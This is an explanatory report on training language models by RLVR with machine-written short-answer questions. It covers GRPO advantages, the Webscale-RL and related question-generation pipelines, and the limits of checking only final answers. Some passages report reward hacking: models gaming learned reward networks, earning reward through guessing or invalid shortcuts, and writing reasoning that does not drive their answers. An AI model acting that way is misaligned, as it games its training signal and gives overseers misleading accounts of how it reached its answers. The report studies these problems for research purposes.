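# Training language models by reinforcement learning on machine-written questions with short checkable answers

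## Reinforcement learning from answers that can be checked

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with a stored correct one, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with matching answers more likely. The method became a standard stage of training after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. It needs many questions, and people have written a limited number whose answers a program can check. Several research groups have therefore had one language model read ordinary text, such as an encyclopedia article or a textbook chapter, and write questions about it that can be answered with a number, a name, a date or a short phrase. A second model then trains on the questions without seeing the text.

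### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and whose data are public at every stage. After pretraining alone, a model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions.

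The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, again token by token. A person or a stronger model has to supply a full response to every question, including the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argued that imitating human reasoning also limits a model to the level of its examples.

Reinforcement learning does not use example responses. The model writes its own, each response is scored, and the training program changes the model's parameters to raise the expected score. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Webscale-RL* that reinforcement learning trains a model on the kind of text it will produce, whereas in pretraining it only continues other people's text. In the older form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score came from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu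 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced that network with a function that tests whether the answer is right. DeepSeek's team also did not use learned scoring networks for its reasoning tasks, having observed that over long training a model finds ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

Olmo 3 went through all these stages, with an extra round of training on pairs of better and worse responses before RLVR. The RLVR stage used about 100,000 questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine.

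### One training step

A step of RLVR starts with a question and its stored reference answer. The model sees only the question and responds several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning, is one rollout. A verifier (a rule, a program or another model) then compares each rollout's final answer with the reference answer. In the simplest scheme, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The training program makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely, then moves on to new questions.

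DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without SFT, ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts per step. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

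The check covers only the final answer, so a rollout gets the full reward if it reaches the right answer by a faulty argument, and no reward if its argument is sound until a mistake in the last line.

How hard should each rollout push on the model? Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the rollouts for the same question as the expectation. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

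$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so the algorithm cannot credit the good steps of an argument separately from the bad ones. The full method also limits how much the model can change in one update, but this limit does not affect the arithmetic here.

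If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages add up to zero.

If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the differences vanish again. The standard deviation is zero too in both cases, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero, and in practice the advantage counts as zero. The model has spent eight attempts on the question and learns nothing from it. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

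| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single success among seven failures gets the largest individual push, but the question as a whole changes the model less than one with an even split of successes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains this by proving that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a question equals the standard deviation in the last column multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. A question therefore produces no update when its rollouts are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves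 the question with probability *p*, this happens to a group of *G* rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In groups of eight, that is about two thirds of the time for a question the model solves one time in twenty, and less than 1% of the time for a question it solves half the time. Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a public collection with measured success rates, the expected share of groups that produce no update was 44%.

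Ettinger and colleagues left the division out of Olmo 3's training because it enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, over five training runs, the division scaled up updates from the hardest questions about 17% more than updates from easy ones. The hard questions differed mainly in how seldom they produced an update at all. Leaving out the division has no effect on a unanimous group, whose advantages are zero either way.

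### Why questions ran short

Because training needed a verifier, the first collections consisted of questions whose answers a program could check. In mathematics a program can compare two numbers or formulas, and in programming it can run the submitted code against tests. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic questions. Its developers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Mathematics had a larger share in the several hundred thousand competition-grade problems that ByteDance's researchers gathered for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). More than 80% were mathematics and the rest were physics and chemistry, and 100,000 problems remained after cleaning. Later public collections expanded to general science, logic and table reading, according to *Reasoning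 Curriculum* (2025).

Cen and colleagues estimate that existing reinforcement-learning datasets contain less than 10 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 45 billion for all of its post-training, of which reinforcement learning is only a part.

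Token counts somewhat overstate the gap, because a model trains on far more text in RLVR than the question file contains. A question of a hundred tokens can produce many rollouts, and those of Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The shortage is of different questions on different subjects.

A developer also cannot keep reusing the same questions, because fewer of them remain useful as the model improves. More and more of its groups come out all correct, while the questions beyond its reach still come out all wrong. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) examined a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 questions. Only about a quarter of the questions were still effective, meaning that the model answered them correctly in some rollouts and wrongly in others. The results also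 suggest that stronger models run out of effective questions sooner, since a stronger model of 4 billion parameters, trained by the same recipe, stopped improving or got worse after about 300 steps, whereas a weaker one had kept improving for more than 2,000.

Writing new questions by hand is slow. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose 2,500 questions took 1,000 people with graduate degrees to assemble. That is an extreme case, since the test was meant to be too hard for the best models of its day, but training sets need hundreds of thousands of questions. Specialist fields often have raw documents but no questions, according to *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026).

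### Three sources of questions

The oldest source of questions is people, who write exams, competition problems and exercises, and post questions with answers on web forums. Developers can collect all of these. RLVR needs only the final answer to each question, so usable questions are easier to find than worked solutions suitable for SFT. But the supply grows only as fast as people write new questions, and it is concentrated in subjects that have competitions.

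Rule-based programs can generate an unlimited number of questions. A script that makes an arithmetic puzzle from random numbers also computes the answer, so the reference answer is correct as long as the script is. The programmer can make the puzzles harder by changing a setting. One public library contains more than a hundred such scripts with matching verifiers. However, a person has to design each new type of puzzle. Lu and colleagues consider it difficult to go beyond a few hundred types, and say that the logical puzzles these scripts produce often require the same patterns of reasoning as existing problems written by people.

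The third source, which the rest of this report covers, is a language model that reads text and writes questions about it. The model is called the generator, and the text it reads is the source document. Cen and colleagues obtained 1.2 million questions this way from a sample of about a million pretraining documents, on subjects from commerce to health care. The generator can take each answer from the document instead of solving the question, so in principle it need not be a strong reasoner. Cen and colleagues did not test this, because they used GPT-4.1 to write questions for a model with 3 billion parameters. The answers are less certain to be correct than those computed by a script, because the generator can misread the document and the document itself can be wrong.

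Questions drawn from text can also test recall instead of reasoning, which is less of a concern with competition mathematics. Imagine a document about a ferry company that carried 800,000 passengers in 2018 and 600,000 in 2019. A generator could ask by what percentage traffic falls when it drops from 800,000 passengers to 600,000, with 25% as the reference answer. This question contains everything the model being trained needs to work out the answer. The generator could also ask in which year the company carried 600,000 passengers, which the model can't work out by reasoning if it has never come across the year. Both questions have short, checkable answers, and a correct answer to either earns the same reward.

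A higher test score after such training can therefore have several explanations. The model may recall more facts, although GRPO limits this because a fact that appears in none of the rollouts earns no reward. The training therefore mostly strengthens what the model could already produce occasionally. The model may also have learned to put a brief answer where the verifier checks for it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, isolated this effect in mathematics by rewarding one model for any boxed answer, right or wrong. A model trained on entirely incorrect reference answers did no better than this one, and its accuracy was 8 to 10% below that of a model trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers in mathematics therefore improves more than format, but this may or may not hold for factual questions, such as those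 about ferry companies.

Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. Some researchers think RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. Others report new abilities after longer training, or when solutions are brought in from outside the model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends treating reported gains in reasoning as provisional until experiments include proper controls. For questions that a machine has written from text, experiments need to show whether a model trained on them reasons better, or only knows more and formats its answers better. The strongest evidence would be transfer, meaning improvement on tasks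 whose facts and format were not in the training questions.

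## Turning documents into questions with short answers

Whether a model can learn to reason from machine-written questions depends partly on which questions the generator writes. Cen and colleagues introduced the Webscale-RL pipeline in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They published the prompt for every step, so readers can follow in detail how the pipeline turns a document into a question.

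### The Webscale-RL pipeline

Of the 1.2 million questions in the finished set, about 550,000 came from web pages, 350,000 from Wikipedia, and 300,000 from collections of mathematics and code.

The first step is to filter the documents. Simple rules discard the obviously poor ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then removes pages that are mostly menus, headers and footers, as well as fragments with too little context to check an answer.

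A smaller and cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labels each remaining document with a domain, such as commerce or health care, and names up to three kinds of reader who might be interested in it, which Cen and colleagues call personas. For a medical text, these might be a medical expert, a patient and a health journalist. The personas are meant to make the questions more varied, since a patient and a journalist would ask different things about the same text.

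GPT-4.1 writes a question and answer for each persona. Its prompt contains the document, the persona and a few example pairs (few-shot examples) from a library for the document's domain. The instructions are to take both question and answer entirely from the document, to keep the answer short and easy to check, and to ask something the persona would want to know.

GPT-4.1-mini then receives the document, question and answer, and checks that the document supports the answer and that the question does not give the answer away (leakage). The pipeline drops any pair that fails either check. Finally, standard evaluation software removes questions that overlap with the benchmarks used to test the trained model.

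Three personas for each of about a million source documents could have produced up to three million pairs, but the filters, the shortage of suitable readers for some documents and the final check removed more than half of them. Lifestyle questions make up more than 8% of the set and commerce questions more than 3%. Older reinforcement-learning collections hardly cover these subjects, though science, mathematics and code still make up a large share of this set.

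To see how varied the questions were, Cen and colleagues plotted 5,000 Webscale-RL questions and 5,000 from Nvidia's Nemotron collection on a two-dimensional map, with questions of similar meaning close together. The Nemotron questions, mainly about mathematics, code and science, clustered in a few regions, while the Webscale-RL questions spread more evenly. The map doesn't show how much of that spread came from the personas and how much from the documents, which covered more subjects to begin with.

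The example that Cen and colleagues printed has two questions, and neither requires much reasoning. The generator wrote them from a Wikipedia article about Alterna Bank, a Canadian bank that operates mainly online. The first, written for a financial analyst, asks whether the bank is a member of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation. The answer is yes, which a model would get right half the time by guessing. The second, written for a commerce student, asks what is notable about how customers reach their accounts, compared with other direct banks. The reference answer is a whole sentence saying that they can use branches for some accounts, and the word "notable" leaves room for other answers.

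### Why a question must stand alone

The model being trained never sees the document, so it cannot find the answer to a question that begins "According to the table above". Cen and colleagues say they instruct the generator to include the necessary context in the question. The generation prompt in their appendix does not contain this instruction, so the generator may have to infer it from the example pairs.

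Take this invented passage:

> The Marrow Hill seed bank opened in 1987 with 4,000 seed samples. Its curator dries each sample to 5% moisture before freezing it. By 2007 the collection had grown ninefold, to 36,000 samples. A leak in the cold room that winter ruined a quarter of them and left 27,000.

A generator might write any of these questions about it:

| Question | Reference answer | Decision |
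|---|---|---|
| A seed bank's collection grew to nine times its original size. A leak then ruined a quarter of the samples and left 27,000. How many samples did the seed bank start with? | 4,000 | Keep |
| To what moisture level does the curator dry each sample? | 5% | Reject: depends on the passage |
| In which year did the Marrow Hill seed bank, founded in 1987, open? | 1987 | Reject: leaked |
| How many seed samples does the Marrow Hill seed bank hold? | 36,000 | Reject: ambiguous |

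The question about the original size includes all the information the model needs to answer it. If 27,000 samples are three quarters of the collection, there were 36,000 before the leak, and a ninth of that is 4,000. This is the only correct answer, and a simple program can check it.

The question about moisture fails because nobody without the passage can tell which curator it refers to. Real seed banks often dry seeds to about this level, so a model might answer 5% anyway, and the reward would then reinforce a guess. Naming the seed bank would identify the subject, but the question would still test only recall. A question stands alone in the weak sense if it identifies its subject, and in the strong sense if it also supplies the facts from which the answer follows. The Alterna Bank questions stand alone only in the weak sense.

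The leaked question contains its own answer, 1987, so the model can copy it. Nearly every rollout will be correct, so the model will learn almost nothing from the question.

The last question has three defensible answers, because the seed bank held 4,000, 36,000 and 27,000 samples at different times. If the reference answer is 36,000, a rollout that gives the latest figure, 27,000, gets no reward. Asking how many samples the seed bank held just before the leak would fix the question.

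Webscale-RL's final check would probably catch only the question that leaks its answer. The other two answers, 5% and 36,000, agree with the passage, and their questions don't give them away. The checking model is also given the passage, so it is less likely to detect that a question lacks context. Keeping such questions out depends mainly on the generator not writing them.

### Other ways to build a question set

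Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, collected questions that people had already asked and answered on the web, instead of writing new ones. They started from WebInstruct, which has about 5 million entries from sites such as StackExchange and educational portals, and went back to the original pages to recover the exact questions and answers. They dropped questions without a clear human-written answer on the page, including those whose answers were visible only to members.

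Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked out the questions with short, checkable answers, which left about 1 million. Mathematics dominated the set, so Ma and colleagues removed mathematics problems below university level, using difficulty labels from a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Finally, Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted every question eight times. They discarded the questions it always got wrong, because these were probably broken, and the ones it always got right, because these were too easy. About 230,000 questions remained, fewer than one in twenty of the original entries.

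In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 192,930 multiple-choice questions, a set they called Syn-QA in an early version of the paper. They say in their overview that the questions come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but in their detailed account they describe two methods, neither of which starts from a web page.

In one method, a model listed subtopics of physics, biology, chemistry and other subjects, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models wrote a question for a given subtopic and level of difficulty. There was no document to extract an answer from, so DeepSeek-R1 solved each question several times, and its most frequent answer became the reference answer. In the other method, models wrote questions with four options from sections and key terms of open textbooks, and another model checked that each question was accurate and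 could stand alone. Only the textbook method turns a document into a question as Webscale-RL does. A companion set of 100,000 mathematics problems used Common Crawl only as inspiration. A model described someone likely to read a given web page, and the prompt for a new problem included that description and a mathematical skill.

The document can also stay in the prompt during training, as it does in *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026). They wrote 46,000 question-answer pairs about books, scientific papers and code, using documents between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens long. They wanted the model to learn to find evidence in a long text, so a question about the moisture level at Marrow Hill would be acceptable.

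Their program cut each document into 64 segments and grouped the segments by topic. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote three candidate questions for each of four groups and listed the segments needed to answer each question. The same model then rated all twelve candidates from 1 to 10. The highest-rated candidate for each document went into the data if its rating was at least 9. One example concerns *The Last American*, a satirical novel from 1889, and asks why a people called the Mehrikans died out after winning a naval war. The answer combines information from four segments in different parts of the book. It is a long sentence giving several causes, which makes it much harder to check than a number or a name.

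If only the final answer earns a reward, finding one useful segment raises the reward only when the model has also found the others that the answer needs. Chen and colleagues prove that the learning signal for a segment is at most proportional to the probability of finding those others. Suppose that an answer needs all four of its segments and that the model finds each independently with probability 0.3. A given segment then makes a difference only when the other three are present, which happens in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of rollouts. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second reward for listing the right segments, and the model can earn part of it before finding all of them.

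### How much still depends on the generator

Cen and colleagues argue that extracting answers makes their data depend less on the problem-solving ability of a teacher, a model whose output another model learns from. The Marrow Hill example partly supports this claim, because reading 4,000 off the page takes less ability than working back to it from 27,000. A journal article can also supply an experimental result that no model could have predicted.

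The question sets differ in how far they rely on extraction:

| Question set | Origin of the reference answer | What a language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Webscale-RL, Cen and colleagues | The document | What to ask, and whether the document supports the answer |
| General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues | A person's answer on a web page | Which questions to keep |
| Syn-QA from subject lists, Akter and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's most frequent answer | The question and the answer |
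| Syn-QA from textbooks, Akter and colleagues | A model's reading of the textbook | What to ask, the options and the answer |
| LongRLVR, Chen and colleagues | The document | What to ask, which segments count as evidence, and the rating |

The questions from subject lists depend completely on the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake on a question, that mistake becomes the reference answer, and a model that answers correctly receives no reward.

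General-Reasoner uses answers written by people, but its last filter depends on a teacher model's ability, because it drops any question that Gemini 2.0 Flash fails in all eight attempts. A question that Gemini solves 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of staying in the data, and one it solves 1% of the time has about an 8% chance. The filter removes broken questions, but it also removes many of the sound questions that are hardest for Gemini.

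Webscale-RL has no such filter, but the questions still depend on the generator. To write the question about the seed bank's original size, a model has to identify which figures can be calculated from the others and select one to leave out, which is close to solving the problem. A weaker generator could copy figures just as accurately but ask only for dates. Even GPT-4.1 used the article on Alterna Bank to ask whether the bank had deposit insurance. The instruction to take the answer entirely from the document may encourage such simple questions, because it discourages ones whose answers must be inferred from the text.

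A generator that misread the Marrow Hill passage might take 27,000 to be the number of samples the leak destroyed, and training would then reward rollouts that matched this wrong reference answer. The final check should catch many such errors, because comparing an answer with a text is easier than solving a problem. But GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller model related to the generator and may misread the same sentence in the same way.

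Chen and colleagues had the same model write and rate the questions. Of about 51,000 documents, 46,000 had a final question it rated 9 or 10. These ratings look lenient, though each question was the best of up to twelve candidates. The ratings carry some information, since a model trained on the best-rated candidates scored 38.6 on a long-document test, compared with 34.8 for one trained on the worst-rated.

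Webscale-RL depends more on teacher models than the argument implies. About 150,000 of its questions come from OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning, where reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to imitate 10,000 explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the reference answers.

Extracting answers from documents spares the generator from having to solve problems, but the quality of the data still depends on how well it reads and chooses what to extract. To measure how much this matters, researchers could have a weak and a strong generator write questions from the same documents, then train separate copies of the same model on each set.

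### Training on raw text without questions

A developer can also do without a generator by having the model predict the text itself. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the beginning of a text and reasons at length before it predicts the next token. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. In one of their illustrations, the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size".

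Many tokens are too predictable to be worth reasoning about. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to measure how uncertain each next token was, and trained only on the uncertain ones. They started from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On the easiest of three sets of uncertain tokens, this model predicted 41.6% correctly without reasoning and only 3.3% when it reasoned first, probably because it had never practised such a task. After training, it predicted 45.1% correctly when it reasoned first. The fairer comparison is with the original 41.6%, which makes the gain 3.5 points, and the trained model has to generate a chain of reasoning for every token to achieve it.

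A token can be uncertain without requiring reasoning. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) points out that a text, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has several valid continuations, and therefore describes the reward as a pseudo-reward. For example, if the original text says "charge size", a model that predicts the equally valid "charge magnitude" earns no reward, even though it reasoned just as well.

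*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) examined 2,048 tokens that had passed an uncertainty filter in training of this kind. The model predicted about 48% of them correctly without reasoning, and this share stayed about the same throughout training, while the model's responses grew shorter. A model can evidently earn much of this reward without learning to reason, and the 41.6% in Dong and colleagues' own results also suggests this.

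Predicting a whole sentence avoids some of the trouble with single tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, who call their method RLPT, gave the model two kinds of task. In one, it reads the text so far and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it fills in a missing sentence between the text before it and the sentence after it. (Lu and colleagues also hide a passage in *Golden Goose*, but offer the model several options to choose from.)

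In RLPT, another language model acts as verifier and gives a reward of 1 if the predicted sentence means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. The wording may differ, so a prediction that says "size" where the text says "magnitude" can still earn the reward. A sensible sentence with a different meaning from the author's earns nothing. Li and colleagues first compared the prediction with only the next sentence, but this was too strict because the model sometimes predicted more than one sentence at a time. They now show the verifier several sentences of the real text.

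Their main result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was a rise from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. The 59.7% was measured after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, so the gain does not come simply from learning to follow the test's instructions. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a 4.6% improvement from using RLPT to continue pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model.

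Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, dispensed with right and wrong predictions altogether. Their model writes a short thought before the next token, and the reward measures how much the thought helped. If *x* is the real next token, the reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{text so far}, \text{thought}) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

where *p* is the probability from the model after the thought and *p̄* is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that does not think first. Suppose that the copy gives the real token a probability of 0.2. A thought that raises this to 0.5 earns log(0.5/0.2), or about +0.92, and a thought that lowers it to 0.1 earns about −0.69. The method needs no verifier. It can also learn from a group of rollouts in which no thought makes the real token the most likely one, since some thoughts will still have helped more than others.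 With a reward of 0 or 1, such a group would usually teach the model nothing.

RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while continual pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9. Writing thoughts takes far more computation than ordinary pretraining, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the comparison model on 35 times as much text to match RLP's computation, and RLP still scored higher. They criticize Dong and colleagues for starting from a model that could already reason, which makes it hard to tell whether Reinforcement Pre-Training would help a model without that ability.

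All three methods are meant to make any text usable for reinforcement learning, but the experiments partly used text that already consisted of problems and answers. Dong and colleagues trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. For mathematical reasoning, Li and colleagues added selected questions and answers to their web text. The general corpora of Hatamizadeh and colleagues included question-and-answer pairs from web pages. The gain from training on ordinary prose alone is therefore less certain than the headline results suggest.

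## The trade-offs of short answers and multiple choice

A short-answer question usually has only one correct response, whereas a text can continue in several ways. But much of what a model could usefully learn does not fit into a few words, and a model can reach the correct short answer by luck or bad reasoning. Multiple choice allows longer answers but makes guessing even easier.

### What short answers make easier

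Cen and colleagues argue that asking the generator for only a short answer, with no explanation, makes its task much simpler, so a cheaper model can do it. It also avoids generating worked solutions, which RLVR would not use. If those solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, 1.2 million questions would require 6 billion tokens of solutions, whereas ten-token answers would require 12 million.

Short answers are also simple to check, which matters because training requires so many checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than five million rollouts. A rule can compare that many pairs of numbers with very little compute, but if the answers were explanations, a capable model would have to read each one. Short answers can still differ in form. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 27 cm and 0.27 m, which are the same length. A rule that compares only the characters would reject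 one if the reference answer were written as the other.

### What does not fit into a short answer

Requiring short answers excludes most proofs, explanations and judgements. For their training set, Akter and colleagues kept an open question only if its reference answer had at most ten words, which would have excluded the long answer about the Mehrikans. Du and colleagues removed questions with several parts and questions with long answers, such as matrices, because their verifier would have had trouble checking them.

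Adding more questions of the same kind does not seem to make up for this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests. Models trained with a verifier scored 29.9 when the questions were mathematical and 35.1 when they came from many subjects on the web. Ma and colleagues' General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3. Models rewarded by a learned model of human preferences scored 47.8 when trained on the same kind of web questions and 61.2 when trained on ordinary chat requests. Part of that advantage is expected, because the preference model rewards much the same qualities as the judge. Still, a verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward a model for explaining its answer well.

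*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes showing the model two responses to an open-ended request and having it choose the better one. A rule can check the choice, which makes judgement trainable. However, the model practises recognizing a good response instead of writing one, and a random guess earns the reward half the time.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

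Suppose a question asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. One rollout divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 in both numbers and also gets 1/4. The second method is invalid (striking out the 3s in 13/39 would give 1/9 instead of 1/3), but both rollouts earn a reward of 1 because only the final answer is checked. If two of eight rollouts divide correctly, two strike out digits and four give wrong answers, GRPO assigns all four successful rollouts an advantage of +1.00. Training then makes both methods more likely.

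Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such accidents matter less than they seem to, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let *p* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. For a large group of rollouts, the average advantages are

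$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so on average training makes sound reasoning more common.

The strength of this effect depends on β, which depends partly on the answer format. The table below assumes that 30% of rollouts contain sound reasoning and that 90% of those reach the right answer.

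| Chance that flawed reasoning gives the right answer | Average advantage of sound reasoning | Average advantage of flawed reasoning | Share of rewards that go to flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, a number that is hard to guess | +1.29 | −0.55 | 11% |
| 25%, a random pick from four options | +0.92 | −0.39 | 39% |
| 50%, yes or no | +0.58 | −0.25 | 56% |
| 90%, a shortcut that nearly always works | 0 | 0 | 70% |

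Even on a yes-or-no question, where most rewards go to flawed reasoning, sound reasoning still earns a higher reward on average. This is not true in the last row of the table, where a shortcut works as often as real reasoning. The rewards then favour neither, and the shortcut is usually shorter. A shortcut that works throughout the question set is more dangerous than striking out digits, which is harmless in a varied set because it fails on almost all other fractions.

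A model can also earn its rewards without using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 types of script-generated puzzles. They cut its reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If even an early cut made no difference, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. Training raised accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 puzzle types the answer came to depend less on the reasoning by this measure.

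Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where the written reasoning had mattered little and been too vague for another model to follow, this version was about as accurate or slightly better. On the remaining puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. They also fixed the problem by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, without reducing accuracy. These were puzzles, but a model has just as little need to reason when asked whether Alterna Bank has deposit insurance.

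Tests that check only final answers also give credit for answers reached by shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for three shortcuts in eleven models' correct answers, namely guessing, numerical search and recalling a formula without deriving it. On difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, these shortcuts produced 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. On easy problems, the rate was 2.2% of all solutions. Ren and colleagues suspect that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. Their results fit this, since the shortcut rate was 42% on one mathematics test and 16% on a comparably hard physics test whose answers are formulas.

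The percentages are rough because a panel of models classified the solutions. Compared with experts' labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues also define shortcuts broadly. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimates their size from the sixth root of the product, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory they had in mind, although the search does establish the answer, since a number has only one factorization into primes.

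When three strong models were told to derive their answers or say that they could not, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost points had therefore come from shortcuts. The study covered only testing, so it does not show how often answers reached by shortcuts are rewarded in training.

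In a few subjects, a program can check more than the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems with separate rewards for the final answer and for a submitted proof, so a correct guess with an invalid proof earns less. The program still does not check every sentence of the reasoning. Questions about ordinary documents rarely come with anything like a formal proof, so question writers have to rely on a format in which wrong methods lead to wrong answers.

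### Does it help to remove the options?

Removing the options from multiple-choice questions is one way to make wrong methods fail. Akter and colleagues tested this using Qwen2.5-7B with eight rollouts per question. They trained one copy of the model on a mix of open and multiple-choice questions. For the other copy, they removed the options and discarded questions that made no sense without them, such as "Which of the following is true?"

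The copy trained only on open questions averaged 56.87% on seven tests, compared with 55.66% for the mixture. Akter and colleagues attribute the difference to guessing, which can earn reward when a question lists options. The evidence for this is thin. The open-question copy scored higher on four of the tests and slightly lower on the other three. More than half of the average gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60% to 65%, a difference of two problems. The average gain on the other six tests was about 0.6 points. Open questions did help on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, which counts in their favour because both tests are multiple-choice.

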